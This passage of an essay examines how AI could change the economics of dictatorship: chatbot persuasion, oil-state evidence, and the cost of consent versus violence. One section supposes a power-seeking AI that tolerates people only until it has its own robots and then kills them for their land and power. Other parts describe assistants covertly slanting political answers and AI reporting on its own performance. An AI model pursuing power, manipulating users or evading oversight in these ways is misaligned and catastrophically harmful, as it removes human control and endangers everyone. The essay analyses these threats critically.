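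Reach matters at least as much as persuasiveness. Suppose 10 million people vote and one side leads by 51% to 49%. The other side needs just over 100,000 people to switch. If its chatbot wins over 3 in every 100 voters who talk to it (an invented figure), about 3.3 million voters would have to talk to it. A network of fake accounts with single-digit views will never reach that many people, but a popular assistant could. Hundreds of millions of people already use general-purpose chatbots every week, and some of them ask about politics.

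Such an assistant could also try to persuade the same person over many conversations. If each conversation had the lasting effect of 1.9 points found in the expert study, and the effects added up, ten conversations would produce a 19-point shift. That is probably too high, because the best arguments come first and people may notice a slant. Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects.

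People who depend on an AI assistant could be less guarded with it. The chatbots in these experiments were unfamiliar to the participants, but people might trust an assistant more after it has helped them for years with taxes and medical worries. It could slant its answers when they asked about a strike or a new law, without needing to start a political argument.

This would be most dangerous if a ruler controlled every assistant in the country. Hackenburg and colleagues note that whoever builds and runs the models can decide which positions they promote, even if everyone has equal access. Chinese chatbots already tend to avoid questions about the 1989 Tiananmen killings. The students in Chen and Yang's experiment could at least have known that banned websites existed, but a person who gets a fluent official answer may not realize that anything is missing.

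Kamenica and Gentzkow's model suggests a limit on how far an AI assistant could win support for a government, since people stop believing a source that praises every ruler. To be believed, the assistant would have to be reliable about most things and admit some of the government's failures.

Small shifts can also matter if they happen to the right people. In the earlier chain of ten protesters, each joins only after the one before. If an AI persuades the tenth to stay home, nine still protest, but if it persuades the second, the first protests alone. A ruler would have to know whom to persuade, and the monitoring tools that governments are building could help identify that person.

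## Whether evidence from dictatorships applies to AI

All the dictators in the datasets and models needed the people they ruled to run factories, pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which explains much of why dictators try to win consent. A ruler with advanced AI might not need those people, and an AI seeking power for itself might eventually not need them at all. A society could also choose to hand its decisions to AI, without anyone having to seize power.

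### The argument from automation

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse*, as Kulveit and colleagues do, that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can vote or revolt against those in charge. When a state relies on income tax, schools, roads and honest courts raise its revenue by making taxpayers richer. If it can tax AI companies instead, it no longer earns back what it spends on schools.

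Drago and Laine compare this with "rentier states," which get most of their income from oil or minerals. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5% of revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They suggest watching for that share to grow until rich countries' budgets look like those of oil states. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil because oil runs out and an oil state still needs people in its ministries and army.

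AI could also weaken the threat of revolt by helping the state find plots early and giving it drones that no armed uprising could beat. Drago and Laine describe a precedent from the Bronze Age, when bronze was scarce and a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Drones controlled by a single office could concentrate power again.

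### What automation does to the price of violence

In an example with invented numbers, a ruler can control the population for a year by consent at a cost of 10. Violence costs 4 for troops and prisons, 12 in lost output because people who are dead, jailed or in exile produce nothing, and 5 for the risk that the troops change sides. The total is 21, so even a ruler with no scruples would choose consent. If automation cut the last two costs by 90% and consent still cost 10, violence would cost 5.7, and that ruler would choose violence.

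| | Direct cost | Lost output | Risk of defection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence without automation | 4 | 12 | 5 | 21 |
| Violence with robot soldiers only | 4 | 12 | 0.5 | 16.5 |
| Violence with an automated economy only | 4 | 1.2 | 5 | 10.2 |
| Violence with both | 4 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 5.7 |
| Consent | | | | 10 |

If AI automates both soldiers and the economy, violence becomes cheaper for the ruler than consent, unless AI also brings the cost of consent below 5.7. With robot soldiers alone, violence remains much more expensive, because the ruler still loses the output of everyone the robots hurt. With an automated economy alone, the two cost almost the same. If both kinds of automation advance together, violence becomes the cheaper choice once the costs they reduce have fallen by about 65%.

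An oil state is already close to the third row, because it gets its money from oil but still relies on human soldiers. If the example is roughly right, small differences between oil states should lead some rulers to rely more on consent and others to rely less on it.

### What oil states do with people they don't need

Oman and Equatorial Guinea fit that prediction. Both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, report that deaths of young children in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the oil money, they fell only from 263 to 109.

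Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to fear. Oil rulers pay for broad welfare when they face an organized mass movement that wants to take over the central government, as Oman's rulers did in the 1960s and 1970s. In the 15 years after such a threat began, secondary school enrollment was 15 percentage points higher than in oil states without one, although the evidence on primary schools was mixed. Separatist movements don't seem to have the same effect, probably because better public services don't satisfy people's demand for their own country.

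This evidence partly contradicts the automation argument, because these rulers paid for consent from people whose work they hardly needed. But they paid because those people could overthrow them. Drago and Laine accept the finding but doubt that it will help, since AI may remove that threat and a ruler who has bought people off can return to repression later. Eibl and Hertog expect welfare to last once it exists because cutting it gives opponents a cause to rally people around, but this protects people only while the ruler has reason to fear such opposition.

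*The Political Economy of Public Sector Employment in Resource Dependent Countries* (Ali and Elbadawi, 2012) presents a simple model in which the amount a small elite shares with citizens depends on the threat of revolt. The elite receives resource income *R*. If the citizens revolt, they succeed with probability *p* and take all of it, so a revolt is worth *pR* to them on average. To prevent one, the elite has to hand out *pR* in government wages.

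Suppose *R* is 100 and a revolt has a 30% chance of success. The elite pays out 30 and keeps 70. If AI weapons cut the chance to 3%, the elite pays out 3. If AI also makes the country ten times richer, the elite pays out 3% of 1,000, which is 30 again, so citizens are as well off as before, although their share has fallen from 30% to 3%. If a revolt has no chance of success, citizens get nothing, however rich the country becomes. In this model citizens' work brings the elite no income, so citizens' only bargaining power is the threat of revolt.

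The Gulf monarchies partly support the hopeful version, in which wealth makes generosity easy. Ali and Elbadawi compare them with more populous Arab oil states for 2000 to 2007. The median Gulf state had more than 20 times as much oil income per head and spent 15 times as much per head on government wages. It was also less repressive, scoring 6.1 on a scale where 8 is the mildest repression, compared with 2.8 for the populous states. Foreign workers do much of the labor in the Gulf, so its citizens may already be about as dispensable to the economy as automation could make people elsewhere. But the evidence comes from a handful of similar monarchies, and the foreign workers get much less of the money.

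Worldwide, oil exporters tend to be more repressive. *A political economy of human rights* covers 141 countries from 1977 to 1999 and finds more killing, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment in oil exporters, after adjusting for wealth, democracy, war and dissent. The explanation is close to the second column of the table: a government that doesn't depend on its citizens' taxes loses less money by hurting them. But the increase was mostly from mild to moderate repression, and oil made little difference to the chance of the most extreme violence.

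Oil money doesn't reliably keep people quiet either. *Buying Quiescence*, a study of 153 autocracies between 1971 and 2016, found no link between reliance on resource income and mass mobilization for democracy. One reason may be that rulers share too little of the money. According to *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020), sharing a large portion of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while sharing a small one can trigger it. A ruler who paid the unemployed a meager basic income might therefore face more conflict than one who paid nothing.

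The effects of falling oil production also suggest that a ruler's need for people matters. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* follows 36 countries whose output peaked and then fell for at least a decade, and reports that the decline led to more democratic government. People in an automated economy couldn't expect the same relief, because AI doesn't run out as oil does.

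### Soldiers who refuse to fire

Rulers of oil states still need soldiers, so these states can't show what happens when a ruler no longer does. In 2011, repression ended a protest movement in Bahrain but backfired in Egypt and Tunisia, where the rulers fell. Tunisia's senior commanders allegedly refused President Ben Ali's orders to attack unarmed crowds indiscriminately, according to Dawson College's *Changing sides doesn’t always make for transformation* (2017).

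Open refusal is the riskiest way for a soldier to resist, so many shirk instead by arriving late, losing equipment or failing to find anyone to arrest. Dawson College quotes the Serbian organizer Ivan Marovic as saying, "Insubordination is easy to punish, but incompetence is not." A robot has no relatives in the crowd it is sent to control, so it has no reason to refuse or shirk.

Leaders can already buy some of this obedience. *Curving the Resource Curse* (2020) cites research showing that oil wealth lets them keep their security forces loyal through military spending, and that nonviolent campaigns fail more often as a state's oil revenue rises.

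The record probably understates how much soldiers restrain rulers. Researchers who study military defection look for cases in which a dictator turned to the army to crush a protest, as *Appendix Mass Protests and the Military* (2018) describes. They miss dictators who never asked because they expected the army to refuse. If robots replaced the soldiers, this unmeasured restraint would disappear.

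However, the ruler's risk of defection may fall by less than 90%. Human soldiers usually refuse a few at a time, so a ruler can replace them. Robots that run the same software could all fail or change sides at once if an engineer had built in a secret loyalty or an enemy found a flaw. Such a person could do far more damage than one disloyal soldier, although the ruler would have far fewer people to worry about.

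### Why consent might stay cheaper

Until a ruler gets from the first row of the table to the fourth, people still build the robots, approve the budgets and guard the factories. Drago and Laine expect AI to replace office workers before robots can do most physical work. For years, a government could hardly need accountants but still need infantry, and consent would remain useful during that time.

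Institutions built before or during those years may matter a lot. Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already relatively democratic did not. This is good evidence that the order of events matters, though Norwegians never had to keep control of a government that had an army of robots.

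Foreign retaliation could also preserve the advantage of consent. In the example, sanctions or the threat of war would need to add just over 4.3 to the cost of violence. But *Mass protests and the resource curse* (Girod, Stewart and Walters, 2018) argues that oil-rich autocracies can withstand foreign and domestic criticism, which makes force work better for them. A country that sold the world's best AI might be even harder to punish. A ruler who rented AI from a foreign company would be much more vulnerable, since the company could cut off the service. A ruler who controlled the whole world would face no foreign retaliation.

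The last reply is that AI may cut the cost of consent faster than the cost of violence. Whether it does depends on how the 10 spent on consent is divided. Suppose 7 goes on pensions, jobs and clinics and 3 on persuasion. If AI makes persuasion 90% cheaper, consent still costs 7.3, more than the 5.7 for violence. If an automated economy also halves the cost of the benefits, consent costs 3.8 and becomes the cheaper option. So cheap food and medicine might do more than cheap propaganda to keep a ruler nonviolent. Persuasion alone could make consent cheaper than violence only if it got people to accept much smaller benefits. The experiments so far don't show that it can, and most of the effect they find fades within months.

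In a rich enough country, though, the difference in cost might hardly matter. If output rose to 10,000, a ruler could easily afford either 10 or 5.7 and could choose for other reasons, such as wanting to be loved or hating a minority. Past dictatorships are weak evidence about that choice because so few dictators could ignore the cost.

The example also leaves out options that could cost less than consent or violence. A ruler could neglect most people and use surveillance to arrest the few who organize. If that cost 2, it would cost less than both consent (3.8) and violence (5.7). Equatorial Guinea's ruler neglected most of the population without AI, and Xu found that Chinese counties with better surveillance spent less on welfare and detained more people. If automation does make consent not worth its cost to a ruler, neglect and surveillance seem more likely than massacre to replace it,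 at least under a human ruler who has no other reason to kill. Many people could still die if the neglect extended to food and medicine.

### An AI with aims of its own

Suppose an AI wants to build as many computers as it can and has no interest in people. At first it would need the cooperation of people who could switch it off, as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*, so the evidence from dictatorships would apply fairly well.

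Once the AI has its own factories and robots, the comparison with dictators mostly fails. Dictators have reason to fear exile or prison after they leave office, and some want admiration or a safe country for their children. An AI would not have to retire, and it may not want admiration or care whether the country is safe. If it relied on other AI systems to fight for it, it might have to keep them loyal, but that would give ordinary people no leverage.

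People also take up land and electricity that the AI could use. Suppose these are worth 8 to it. Killing everyone would then lose it 5.7 and gain it 8, which leaves it 2.3 better off. Even if it could win people's consent without losing anything, it would do better by killing them. Some human rulers have reasoned this way about a minority's land, but a ruler would rarely want to rule an empty country.

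At this point, human contentment would matter to an AI only if the AI valued it or something close to it. Training might produce such a value. An AI trained to win approval might keep seeking it, though it could then prefer drugged, grateful people to free ones. An AI might also care about people a little, which could be enough to keep everyone comfortable in a very rich economy. Elon Musk expects that humans will be "like pet Labradors" to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. People keep their Labradors happy because they like dogs, not because they fear a revolt. Whether an AI would like people depends on how its developers train it, and the history of dictatorship provides no evidence about that.

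### Handing over power by choice

In November 2026, AI executives argued publicly about whether people should willingly hand decisions to superintelligent AI. The Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand over authority to such systems, and in many cases should. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. Supporters of a handover compare it to switching to self-driving cars. They argue that it makes sense for people to drive much less once statistics show that these cars are safer, and that once AI can prevent disasters better than any human, refusing to let it looks irrational or even unethical.

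Mills also quoted Amodei as saying that people will want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but noted that Amodei thinks people should keep making many other decisions even if they make them worse than AI would. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

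Amodei answered the same day, writing that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes." *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it finish a particular task, such as designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks on the topic.

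He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with that criticism (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). These executives compete, and Anthropic had gone public a week earlier, so all of them had commercial reasons to sound reassuring. Amodei and Altman both say that people should stay in control, and both sell systems that take over more and more work.

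Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a task is reasonable, but AI can end up governing by doing enough tasks. Suppose a benefits office uses AI to check claims, and officials gradually stop reading its decisions because they are nearly always right. If another AI then handles the appeals, AI decides who gets the benefits they need to pay rent, even though no legislature voted to let it govern.

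By doing some tasks themselves, people also protect their control over the rest. Autonomous weapons might help defend a democracy, as Amodei argues, but they would replace soldiers who could refuse an unlawful order.

Delegation becomes engineered consent when someone has deliberately produced it. A patient who lets a surgeon operate, by contrast, has freely delegated a life-or-death decision. Other people have checked the surgeon's record, the patient can refuse, and the surgeon's authority ends with the operation.

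If a company ran a country's hospitals with AI and was the only source of figures on the AI's mistakes, it could hide the bad figures. Patients might then sincerely support a system they would reject if they knew more, much as the students in Chen and Yang's experiment trusted their government less after reading uncensored news. Publishing the figures would show how much of the support was engineered, but only if people could understand them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore."

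Or suppose the company is honest about mistakes but keeps its prices low until no human doctors are left. Patients still choose the AI, but refusing would mean having no doctor. If the company planned this, it engineered their consent by making them dependent. If nobody planned it, the patients are just as dependent, but the process is gradual disempowerment.

Dependence could go further. Mills describes a possible economy from Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people, perhaps based on human values. People's approval of those systems would be as hard to interpret as a pensioner's support for the government that pays the pension.

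So a country that freely hands a job to an AI also needs to be able to take it back. A legislature that lets a central bank set interest rates can repeal the law, and other economists could do the job. A vote every five years on whether to keep an AI system would offer much less protection if the AI wrote the report on its own performance and everyone who could replace it had retired. To keep a real choice, a country could have people run the benefits office without AI for one month a year and publish the results, even if they made more mistakes.
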